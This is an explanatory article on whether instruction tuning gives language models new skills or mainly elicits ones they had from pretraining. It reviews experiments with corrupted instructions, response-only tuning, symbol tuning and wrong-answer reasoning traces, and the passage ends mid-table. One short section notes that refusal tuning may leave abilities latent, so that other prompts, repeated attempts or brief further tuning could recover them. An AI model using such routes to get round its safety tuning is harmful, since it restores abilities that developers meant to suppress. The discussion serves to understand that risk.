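# Does instruction tuning teach language models skills, or mainly shift what they output?

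## Instruction tuning and two accounts of what it changes

Instruction tuning is a stage in the making of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers take a model that can continue a piece of text and train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it learns to answer requests. The stage is standard practice and takes little computation compared with the training before it. It is less clear whether the model learns new skills and facts from the examples, or already had most of them and the examples mainly change which ones show up in its output. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) still call it unclear whether tuning improves reasoning or merely induces surface-level pattern matching.

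### Why a base model may not answer

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that might come next. A program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations of a prompt. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a vast collection of text. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further.

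Pretraining trains a model to produce plausible continuations of text, and an answer is only one plausible continuation of a question. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, a base model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a sensible guess if the text is a quiz. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce two similar failures from early work on GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response to a request to translate "The small dog" into French was an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

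Such outputs do not show whether the model has the fact or the skill. A model that follows one question about capitals with another may still give "Paris" a very high probability after the words "The capital of France is", or it may not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, starts from the observation that bigger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. To address this, people first wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the researchers then tuned GPT-3 on them.

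### How the tuning works

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses. People write some pairs by hand, convert others from older datasets with templates, and generate others with language models. One collection, Flan 2022, has 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks, according to Jurafsky and Martin. A chat template then joins each pair into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where the user's words end and the response starts.

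The model assigns a probability to each token in the sequence, given the tokens before it. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is the same as in pretraining except for what the RLHF Book calls prompt masking. The tokens of the instruction do not count, so the model learns to produce responses and does not learn to predict what users ask. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the objective for a whole response, and splitting the response into its tokens gives the sum on the right:

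$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x$ the instruction, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it, and $p_{\text{demo}}$ the distribution of demonstration pairs. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of pairs and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Training a model to reproduce given target texts in this way is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and instruction tuning is one kind of SFT.

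An example with invented numbers shows which tokens add most to the training loss. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstrated response is "The capital of France is Paris." The base model gives the opening "The" a probability of only 0.02, because another question seems more likely to come next, but it gives "Paris" 0.95 after the five words before it. With natural logarithms, "The" adds 3.9 to the loss and "Paris" adds 0.05, so training on this pair mostly changes whether the model answers at all. Now suppose another response states the dose of an obscure drug, and the base model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.001. That token alone adds 6.9 to the loss, and reducing this amount means changing what the model outputs about the drug. The objective is the same in both cases and, as Li and Liu point out, requires only that the demonstrated responses become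 more likely, wherever they came from.

Full-parameter tuning lets training change every weight in the model, in small steps. For OLMo 2, an open family of models, the peak learning rate (which scales the size of each step) was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in supervised fine-tuning. The common alternative, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and trains only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many.

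### Acquisition and elicitation

Acquisition means giving a model an ability or knowledge it lacked before tuning, and elicitation means making it use an ability it already had. People often assume acquisition when they talk about tuning. Jurafsky and Martin write that the tuned model learns the tasks in its training data and gets better at following instructions in general. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends instruction tuning as an effective way to turn general models into experts in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

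The elicitation account is now at least as common among people who study tuning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant perspective in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, though their own position is mixed. They hold that SFT encodes new information by the same process as pretraining, on far less data. Both accounts can be true of one training run, which could elicit the habit of answering questions about capitals and also teach the dose of a drug. The dispute is about how much of the measured improvement comes from each.

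Drawing the line precisely is harder than it looks. Li and Liu treat the tuned model as a reweighting of the base model:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{\beta}E(x,y)\Big]$$

The base model supplies $p_0$. The term $E$, which they call an energy, is low for responses that the training signal favours; $\beta$ controls how far the result may differ from the base model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For SFT they set $E = -\beta\log(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$. Substituting this into the formula cancels $p_0$ and leaves exactly $p_{\text{demo}}$. The formula therefore fits any change, provided the base model gave each demonstrated response some probability, which language models do for practically every string of tokens.

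To address this difficulty, Li and Liu introduce accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more frequent, while what they call creation enlarges the set. Suppose a base model solves a kind of problem in one attempt out of 200, and not by luck, and the tuned model solves it in 100 out of 200. Under this definition, even that large a change is elicitation. The drawback is that the boundary depends on the budget, so a researcher who allows ten thousand attempts will classify more changes as elicitation than one who allows ten.

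### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known version of the elicitation account in *LIMA*, where they tuned a model on only a thousand examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They add that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

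The superficial alignment hypothesis is a bold claim, but Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that its terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions. As a result, supporters have defended it on different grounds. Some stress how few examples tuning needs, others how few weights it must change (LoRA usually adds less than one per cent to a model's parameter count), and others that a careful prompt can do the same job without training. Critics have read the hypothesis as implying that performance should level off after very little tuning, and have attacked that implication. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since proposed a formal version, in terms of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

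Without these definitions, it is unclear how to classify gains from chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose tuning leads a model to write out its working, and it then gets more sums right. One reader could call this a change of format, which supports the hypothesis, while another could call it a new reasoning skill, which counts against it. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a consistent response style helps the model form a chain of thought, so even on their view format and accuracy can't be cleanly separated.

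### What changes when the data change

Even with loose definitions, the two accounts lead to different expectations about experiments in which researchers tune copies of the same base model on datasets with different content and compare the scores. These experiments need a control dataset that matches the relevant data in size and format but lacks the content being tested. For example, the control for 5,000 medical questions with one-letter answers could be 5,000 history questions with one-letter answers.

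| Tuning data | Expected if acquisition drives the gain | Expected if elicitation drives the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct | Gain, mostly on the subject taught | Gain, also on subjects absent from the data |
| Same format, unrelated subject | Little gain on the test subject | About the same gain |
| Relevant questions, corrupted answers | Gain vanishes or turns into a loss | Much of the gain survives if the format does |

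Researchers have corrupted the tuning data in several ways. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, simplified the definitions of the training tasks or supplied misleading examples. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, made a more controlled comparison. They gave a base model multiple-choice questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and built two tuning sets of equal size from the questions it got wrong. One set paired each question with the correct answer, and the other paired the same questions with the model's own wrong answers. Only the first set contains facts that the model appeared to lack, so the acquisition account predicts that tuning on it should work better, while the elicitation account gives no reason to expect a difference in its favor.

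In the extreme case, the training answers are random. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider labels drawn uniformly from $k$ options, regardless of the question. No predictor can do better than giving each option equal probability, which has an expected loss of $\log k$ per label. Their learner starts near those equal probabilities, so training on such labels doesn't help it predict new ones. But a real base model may put most of its probability on text that isn't one of the options, and random labels can still teach it to name an option.

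A uniform shift is a change in performance that has about the same size and pattern whichever dataset the model was tuned on. For example, tuning on medical, legal or cooking data might raise a medical exam score by four points in each case. Content found only in the medical dataset cannot explain a gain that cooking data also produce. Something common to all three datasets could explain it, and that may be a newly acquired skill, such as following instructions in general.

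The opposite result, in which relevant data beats irrelevant data, is more ambiguous than the table suggests, because relevant data could win simply by picking out the right existing ability. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" can be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model may be capable of all three, and a single example can show which one the task requires. If eight readings of a task are equally likely and an example fits only one, that example removes three bits of uncertainty without teaching any arithmetic.

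Several measurements help separate these possibilities. Format compliance is the share of outputs that are valid answers in the required form, whether right or wrong. If a model that guesses at random on a four-option test goes from 40 to 100 per cent valid answers, its accuracy rises from 10 to 25 per cent with no gain in knowledge. Domain understanding is ability in a field that chance and answer format don't explain, and that remains when problems are reworded or restructured. For example, a model with this ability still finds the right dose after someone rewrites the patient's case.

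Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from those in the tuning data, such as better sentiment analysis after tuning on translation and summarising. It is easy to overstate when the tuning data include other datasets for the task being tested. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection, includes 25 datasets for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), so withholding one leaves 24 for the same task in training. Researchers usually avoid this by grouping datasets by type of task and withholding a whole group, as Jurafsky and Martin describe.

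Token distribution shift is the difference between the next-token probabilities of a base model and its tuned version on the same text. In the French capital example, a large shift on "The" and almost none on "Paris" would fit elicitation. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with applying this comparison to instruction tuning in 2024.

### Why the answer matters

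Companies and researchers report that post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, improves scores. On Li and Liu's analysis, a higher score shows that the model now tends to behave differently, though readers naturally take it as a sign of new ability. Showing that the model can do something it couldn't do before requires evidence about what the base model could produce with more attempts or a better prompt. The difference matters to a hospital that tunes a model on medical questions, because if the model has only learned to answer in the right form, tuning hasn't added any medical knowledge.

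The difference also matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues observe that testing only the untuned model can fail to distinguish a latent ability from an absent one. If a dangerous ability is latent, people may be able to bring it out with only a little data and computing power.

The same reasoning applies to taking abilities away. Developers tune models to refuse certain requests. If this tuning only shifts probabilities, the unwanted ability remains in the model but is less likely to appear, and a different prompt, many repeated attempts or a short run of further tuning might recover it. If tuning can instead remove the ability, anyone who wants it back has to teach it again. Donoway and colleagues expect teaching an ability to require more information than recovering one, and the amount to be easier to predict.

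## Experiments that remove or corrupt the content of the training data

An experiment by Kung and Peng raised the question that much of the later work addresses. By 2023, researchers had shown that instruction tuning raised scores on tasks absent from the training data, and many concluded that tuned models had learned to follow instructions. Kung and Peng tested that conclusion by corrupting the instructions before training and measuring how much of the improvement remained. Most of it remained, and a program that guessed at random scored about as well as some of the tuned models.

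### Damaged definitions and misleading examples

They used Super-NaturalInstructions, training on 756 tasks and testing on 119 others. Their main model was a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older language model from Google. Each training prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two solved examples and a new item, and the model learned to produce the correct answer.

Kung and Peng deleted everything from the task definitions except the output space, the set of permitted answers. In one task, the model reads a story with two possible middle sentences and picks the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified version of its three-sentence definition is just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, which have no list of labels, they deleted the whole definition.

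They damaged the solved examples in a different way. They call an example delusive if its input and output are of the right kind but the output is wrong for that input. One task asks for containers by analogy, so the correct answer to "soda : can. water : ?" is "bottle". A delusive example might give some other container.

Neither simplifying the definitions nor using delusive examples reduced performance much. LLaMA-7B, a larger model from Meta, got 4.4 per cent of the classification questions exactly right before tuning, 59.2 per cent after tuning with full definitions, and 56.6 per cent after tuning with simplified ones. The simplified definitions therefore produced about 95 per cent of the gain. On free-text tasks, they produced about 91 per cent of the gain in ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. T5 models trained with delusive examples matched those trained with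 correct examples with up to 50 training items per task. At 200 items per task, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better.

The training data was less corrupted than the word "delusive" suggests. A prompt with a simplified definition still contained solved examples, and a prompt with a delusive example still contained the full definition. More importantly, the answers the model was trained to produce were correct in both cases, so even a model tuned on delusive data saw thousands of correct answers.

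Damaging the definitions or examples lowers scores more at test time than during training. When Kung and Peng put delusive examples into the test prompts, scores dropped for every version of the model, mostly on analogy tasks like the one about containers. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on general instructions. Simplifying the definitions in its test prompts lowered its free-text score from 44.4 to 34.8, but its classification score only from 45.1 to 41.7. So tuned models use the definitions and examples in a prompt, but they can do so without having been trained on accurate ones. This is perhaps because pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, as Kung and Peng acknowledge.

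### How much of the gain is format

To find out where the gain came from, Kung and Peng built a baseline that picks one of the permitted answers at random. It scored 42.6 per cent exact match on the classification tasks, which implies that many of them have only two or three options. Tuning T5 on a single item per task raised its score by 30 points, from 12.78 to 43 per cent, which is barely above the random baseline.

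A correct answer to a classification question must be one of the permitted labels, so exact match splits into two factors:

$$\text{exact match} = \text{format compliance} \times \text{accuracy among valid answers}$$

In the same comparison, on the same tasks and with the same single training item per task, format compliance rose from 27 to 97 per cent. Dividing exact match by compliance gives the accuracy among valid answers before and after tuning:

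$$\frac{12.78}{27} \approx 47.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{43}{97} \approx 44.3\%$$

On these figures, better compliance with the answer format explains the whole gain in exact match. Accuracy among valid answers fell slightly. If it had stayed at 47.3 per cent, the rise in compliance alone would have brought exact match to 45.9 per cent, more than the tuned model achieved.

The drop from 47 to 44 per cent is not good evidence that tuning damaged anything, because the two percentages cover different questions. The untuned model's percentage covers only the quarter or so of questions to which it gave a valid answer, and these may have been easier or had fewer options. Constrained decoding avoids the problem by restricting the model's output to the permitted labels, so every answer is valid. Kung and Peng applied it to two instruction-tuned models, TK-Instruct (T5 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions)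 and T0, which other researchers had tuned on a different collection of tasks.

| Model | Valid answers (%) | Exact match (%) | Accuracy among valid answers (%) | Exact match with constrained decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.7 | 42.7 | – |
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.8 | 47.3 | – |
| T5, one item per task | 97 | 43 | 44.3 | – |
| TK-Instruct, ten items per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
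| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 51.3 |

The fourth column is exact match divided by compliance, and for T0 and TK-Instruct it comes within about a point and a half of the score under constrained decoding. T0's raw score is well below guessing, but when it had to pick a permitted label, it beat guessing by almost nine points and also beat TK-Instruct. The raw scores alone would therefore have ranked the two models the wrong way round. Unfortunately, the entry for untuned T5 is missing. A score near 47 per cent there would have settled how much this model gained beyond format.

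Kung and Peng conclude that the gains of instruction tuning may come from learning the output format and guessing. This describes T5 very well after one training item per task, but it describes other results in the same paper poorly. With 200 items per task, T5 reached 52 per cent exact match. Perfect compliance with the output format at the earlier accuracy would have given only 44.3 per cent, so the model must also have become better at choosing among the valid labels. LLaMA-7B reached 59.2 per cent, more than 16 points above guessing, and stayed 14 points above even with simplified definitions. We can't tell from these scores whether tuning taught the models to choose better or brought out an ability from pretraining.

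### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and replaced every instruction in the 1,030 examples of Zhou and colleagues' LIMA dataset with an empty string. In this method, which they call response tuning, the model trains on good responses without the requests they answer. The training objective is otherwise unchanged, but the model learns $p(y)$, the probability of a response by itself, instead of $p(y \mid x)$, its probability given the instruction. In a blog post of the same title, Hewitt recalls expecting a nonsense model. He had included the experiment as an extreme case that he "just wanted to 'make sure' didn't work".

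Response tuning worked to a fair extent. Hewitt and colleagues compared each model with an instruction-tuned copy of the same base model on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses to an instruction is better, with a correction for the advantage of longer responses. Two equally good models would each win 50 per cent of the time. The response-tuned version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3 per cent of its comparisons and the untuned version won 2.4 per cent. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 per cent.

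The researchers checked several less interesting explanations for the result. First, Llama-2's pretraining data may already have contained instruction-tuning examples, as is increasingly common. But the result was the same for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include any. Second, the markers around the text, which contain the words "user" and "assistant", might have cued the desired behaviour. When the letters A and B replaced those words, the win rate was still 41.8 per cent. Third, the instructions might have been recoverable from responses that repeat them, as in "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets". After GPT-4 found 99 responses that begin this way and rewrote them without the repetition, OLMo-7B still won 43.3 per cent of the time.

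Their own explanation is that the base model can already match responses to instructions but rarely shows it, because it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all. To test the first half of this, they drew pairs of instructions with their responses, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and counted how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

holds, meaning that the model gives the right response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Chance is 50 per cent. The inequality held for 80.4 per cent of pairs with untuned Llama-2-7B and 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning, and for OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities whatever their content, so a short mismatched response can beat a long correct one, and these percentages probably understate how well the models match. Either way,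 instruction tuning did not improve the matching.

Some invented numbers illustrate how training on responses alone could then be enough. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives relative weights of 0.9 to another request, 0.01 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.0001 to a poem. Response tuning multiplies the weight of all response-like text by, say, 500. The weights become 0.9, 5 and 0.05, and the recipe now has a probability of about 84 per cent. The training contained nothing about which response belongs to which request, so the recipe is more likely than the poem only because the base model already gave it a higher weight.

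### Training on a single kind of task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good responses, so its success may depend on that range. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning on five datasets, each with only one kind of input and output, so the responses are the wrong kind for almost every request. The datasets paired titles with poems, names of dishes with recipes, short descriptions with Python snippets, grade-school maths problems with worked solutions, and the ratings of two players with chess games.

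| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Maths solutions | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The judge again compared each model's responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. It preferred the responses of models tuned on four of the five datasets far more often than it preferred the untuned base model's. When asked how the American states got their names, the models tuned on poems and on maths both wrote ordinary explanations in prose. However, many of the maths model's responses to unrelated questions ended with four hash signs and a number, as all the maths training solutions do. On requests that closely resembled the training problems, the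 model also kept to the style and notation of those solutions.

These models still lose at least two times in three, but the elicitation account fits the pattern well. A dataset of 571 poems contains no information about how states got their names, so whatever the poem-tuned model wrote on that subject came from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a company that tunes a model for one narrow job should test it as if it were releasing a general chatbot, because the model may act like one on unfamiliar requests.

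The chess-tuned models were the exception. They answered nearly every request with a chess game, and their win rates stayed close to those of the base models. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If nearly every training response starts with one of a few moves, the model can learn to start that way whatever the prompt. Nobody tested that explanation, but the result rules out the idea that tuning on just any text makes a model follow instructions.

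### Three hand-written rules

Why would such different datasets have a similar effect? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the change from a base model to one that follows instructions is simple, so that many kinds of training bring it about by accident. To show that a simple change can be enough, they wrote one by hand, with no training at all. At each step they multiply the base model's probability for a token $w$ by a second probability that depends only on a few rules:

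$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{w'} p_{\text{base}}(w' \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w' \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is all the text so far. This construction is known as a product of experts, and a token needs a reasonable probability under both distributions to do well. Each rule gives every token a score, and a softmax function turns the total $r(w, x)$ into a probability proportional to $e^{r(w,x)}$. The constant of proportionality is the same for every token and cancels against $Z$, which leaves

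$$p_a(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}$$

This has the same form as Li and Liu's reweighting formula, applied token by token, with a hand-written term instead of a learned one. A score of −4 multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018.

| Rule | Score | Effect on the token's weight | Win rate without the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the end-of-response token after $n$ tokens | $15n/250$ | × 20 at 50 tokens, × 400 at 100 tokens | 10.4 |
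| Change 15 fixed tokens at every step | −3 to −6 for eight tokens, +1 for seven | × 0.05 to × 0.0025, or × 2.7 | 16.3 |
| Lower every token already used | −1.5 | × 0.22 | 14.3 |

Hewitt's blog post explains the reason for each rule. Base models write for too long, so the program makes stopping more likely as the response grows. They also tend to repeat the prompt's formatting or produce stock phrases such as "I don't know", so the second rule lowers the weights of the angle bracket and vertical bar used in that formatting, and of words such as "I", "We" and "should". It also slightly raises the weights of the exclamation mark and of symbols for lists and headings. The program penalizes words already used because base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then produced variations on it.

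With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about the same as the best of the single-task models. The rules take around 20 lines of Python and contain no facts and no example of a question with its answer. They also do not depend on what the user wants, since the published code uses the instruction's text only to apply the penalty for used words to it as well. So the base model supplied both the information in the responses and their connection to the requests.

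The experiment is weaker evidence of what tuning does. Hewitt thinks models probably don't learn these rules in single-task tuning, and calls the result a constructive proof that some simple operations are enough. The win rate of 24 per cent is also well below the 50 per cent that would indicate parity with ordinary tuning on LIMA, which may produce better style, better content or both. The responses were uneven in quality, and in one example the model answered the question about state names with general facts about the United States. The judge picks the better of two responses, so none of these win rates measures how much a model knows or how well it reasons.

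### Noisy instructions

Benchmarks with correct answers fill part of that gap. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tuned four recent base models on about 123,000 examples, with the instructions corrupted in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. They divided the corrupted instructions evenly among six methods: deleting common function words, shuffling a quarter of the words, deleting a quarter, replacing a quarter with another model's guesses, inserting extra words and adding spelling mistakes. They left the rest of each example unchanged, including the response and any passage the instruction refers to.

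They then tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, 23 difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). The scores below are for normal test prompts, with solved examples for all three benchmarks and written-out reasoning for BBH and GSM8K. Each cell gives the model's score before tuning, after tuning on clean instructions, and after tuning with every instruction damaged, in that order.

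| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.3 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 66.7 / 66.8 / 66.6 | 79.9 / 80.6 / 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8 / 65.8 / 66.0 | 64.5 / 63.0 / 66.2 | 56.3 / 58.4 / 58.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 85.7 / 85.8 / 85.8 | 82.7 / 83.8 / 83.6 | 88.8 / 90.0 / 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75.8 / 78.1 / 78.6 | 78.3 / 81.8 / 81.7 | 80.2 / 82.3 / 82.0 |

These results support the elicitation account less strongly than they first appear to, because many of the cells carry little information. On MMLU, three of the four models gained nothing from clean instructions, so there was no gain for noise to destroy. The bottom row, for Llama-3.1 70B, is more useful. That model gained between two and three and a half points on each benchmark from clean instructions, and almost exactly as much or slightly more from damaged ones.

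The gain is much larger when the models answer BBH questions directly, without writing out their reasoning. Qwen-2.5 72B scored 26.4 per cent before tuning, 66.6 per cent after tuning on clean instructions and 67.1 per cent after tuning on damaged ones. Before tuning, it scored lower than the 7B model, which scored 31.0 per cent, even though it scored 82.7 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. The untuned 72B model therefore seems to have had more trouble with the form of the answer than with the problems, although the decomposition can't confirm this without compliance figures.

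As in the experiments by Kung and Peng, noise did far more harm in the test instructions than in the training instructions. Damaging all the test instructions in the same six ways lowered the BBH score of Qwen-2.5 72B, tuned on clean instructions, from 83.8 to 70.8 per cent. Damaging all the training instructions had lowered its score by 0.2 points. Even after tuning on only damaged instructions, Llama-3.1 70B was sensitive to particular words. In a question about which phrase has "the correct adjective order", replacing "correct" with "following" led it to the wrong answer.

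The researchers suggest that noise acts as regularisation, which stops the model from relying too closely on particular wordings. That may explain some of the half-point improvements, but those are small and inconsistent across models. A simpler reading is that the wording of the training instructions mattered little. In an extreme version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words of every instruction in the GPT4-Alpaca dataset before tuning Llama-3.1 8B on it. The model scored 58.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 56.0 per cent after tuning on the original instructions, a difference about as large as the spread between runs.

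The choice of dataset made a much bigger difference than shuffling the instructions. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the scores here are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The untuned Llama-3.1 8B scored 33.5 per cent. Tuning on Dolly, whose responses people wrote, left it at 32.8 per cent, while tuning on GPT4-Alpaca, whose responses came from GPT-4, raised it to 60.2 per cent. Tuning on GPT4-Alpaca with all the words in its instructions shuffled gave 61.3 per cent. The two datasets also differ in size and in the tasks they cover, so the comparison can't isolate the quality of the responses. But a 27-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that any tuning data will do.

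### Random labels in symbol tuning

Corruption had a very different effect in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Symbol tuning is meant to make a model better at working out a task from solved examples in its prompt. The training prompts contain no instructions, and arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels. In a sentiment task, every positive review in a prompt might have the label "foo" and every negative one "bar". The next prompt uses different symbols, so the model can label a new review correctly only by working out the pattern from the examples. Wei and colleagues built such prompts from 22 classification datasets and about 30,000 symbols.

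They started from Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks, and tested on eleven tasks that neither stage of training had included. The gains were largest when the test prompts also used arbitrary labels. On those prompts, the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.0 to 71.4 per cent with an instruction and from 50.5 to 60.3 per cent without one. The model also improved from 56.1 to 67.2 per cent at inferring simple operations on lists of numbers, although the training data contained no such problems.

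Two controls show that these gains depended on the content of the data. In one, Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on ordinary instruction data for the same number of extra steps. The 62B model reached 59.9 per cent on prompts with arbitrary labels and an instruction, and 56.3 per cent on the list problems, so extra training alone accounted for little of the gains.

The other control corrupts the labels. Instead of giving every positive review in a prompt the same symbol, Wei and colleagues drew a new random symbol for each example. The prompts looked the same and came from the same datasets, but they no longer contained a pattern to find. Models tuned on these data did no better on test prompts with arbitrary labels than models without symbol tuning, and sometimes did worse. The experiment left out the largest model to save computation. On test prompts with meaningful labels, however,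 the random version hurt the smallest model less than ordinary symbol tuning, which had made it six or seven points worse.

### Why the labels mattered in symbol tuning

The models' starting points explain part of the difference. Untuned T5 gave valid answers to about a quarter of the classification questions, LLaMA-7B got 4.4 per cent of them right, and Llama-2-7B tended to repeat the formatting of the prompt. All of these models could improve a great deal just by learning to answer in a suitable form, and the damaged data still contained plenty of examples of that. Flan-PaLM had already made that gain during its instruction tuning, so any further improvement had to come from something else, and a large gain from format no longer hid the effect of the labels.

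Which part of the data the researchers corrupted also matters. Kung and Peng damaged the prompt and kept the correct response, as did the noisy-instruction study, and a model can often tell what the task is from an input and its correct response. In the randomised version of symbol tuning, the response was random. None of the experiments with damaged instructions used the harsher test of training a model on wrong answers or faulty reasoning.

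Response tuning is compatible with this. Hewitt and colleagues removed the link between instruction and response completely and lost little performance because the base model already had that link, as the ranking test showed, and nothing in the training data contradicted it. Pretraining can't supply a link between a positive review and "foo", because the researchers chose the symbol at random for that prompt. The model has to get the link from the examples, which don't help when each has its own random symbol. If each symbol is an independent draw from 30,000, the $\log k$ limit that Donoway and colleagues describe for random labels is about 10.3 per label. A model can reach this limit just as easily without using the examples, so training doesn't reward using them.

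Relevant data clearly worked better in symbol tuning, but this is not clear evidence that the models learned a new skill. Wei and colleagues also tested prompts with flipped labels, in which every positive review is labelled "negative" and the model should follow the examples rather than the word's ordinary meaning. Models that had only been pretrained could do this to some extent. Instruction tuning removed most of this ability. The 62B version of Flan-PaLM scored 23.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. After symbol tuning it scored 57.5 per cent, and on average the symbol-tuned models did about as well as the pretrained models or somewhat better. Symbol tuning changed the larger models' MMLU scores by no more than about a point. At least part of the labels' effect was therefore to restore a way of using the prompt that the models had before instruction tuning.

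## Training on wrong answers and random rewards

Damaging the responses is a harsher test than damaging the instructions. Chains of thought in mathematics suit this test because a program can sort them into right and wrong by checking the final answer. Several groups have tuned models only on solutions with wrong answers. In the largest comparison, this raised scores almost as much as tuning on solutions with right answers. In other experiments wrong solutions helped much less, and in one they ruined the model. The solutions were more badly wrong in some experiments than in others, which explains much of the disagreement.

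### Damaging the content or the order of the steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned, on 4,618 solutions to hard maths problems. They had generated the solutions with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and all had correct answers. Each solution, or trace, starts with a long passage in which QwQ tries an approach, checks it and sometimes backtracks, and ends with a tidy write-up. Tuning on these traces raised the model's average score on four maths benchmarks from 54.2 to 66.3 per cent.

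They then repeated the tuning on damaged data. To damage the content, they used the same number of traces with wrong final answers, replaced digits with random digits, or removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". To damage the structure, they had another model split the thoughts into steps. They shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from the solutions to other problems, but left the write-up at the end intact.

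| Change to the training traces | Average score (%), with the share of digits, phrases or steps affected |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 54.2 |
| Correct traces, unchanged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
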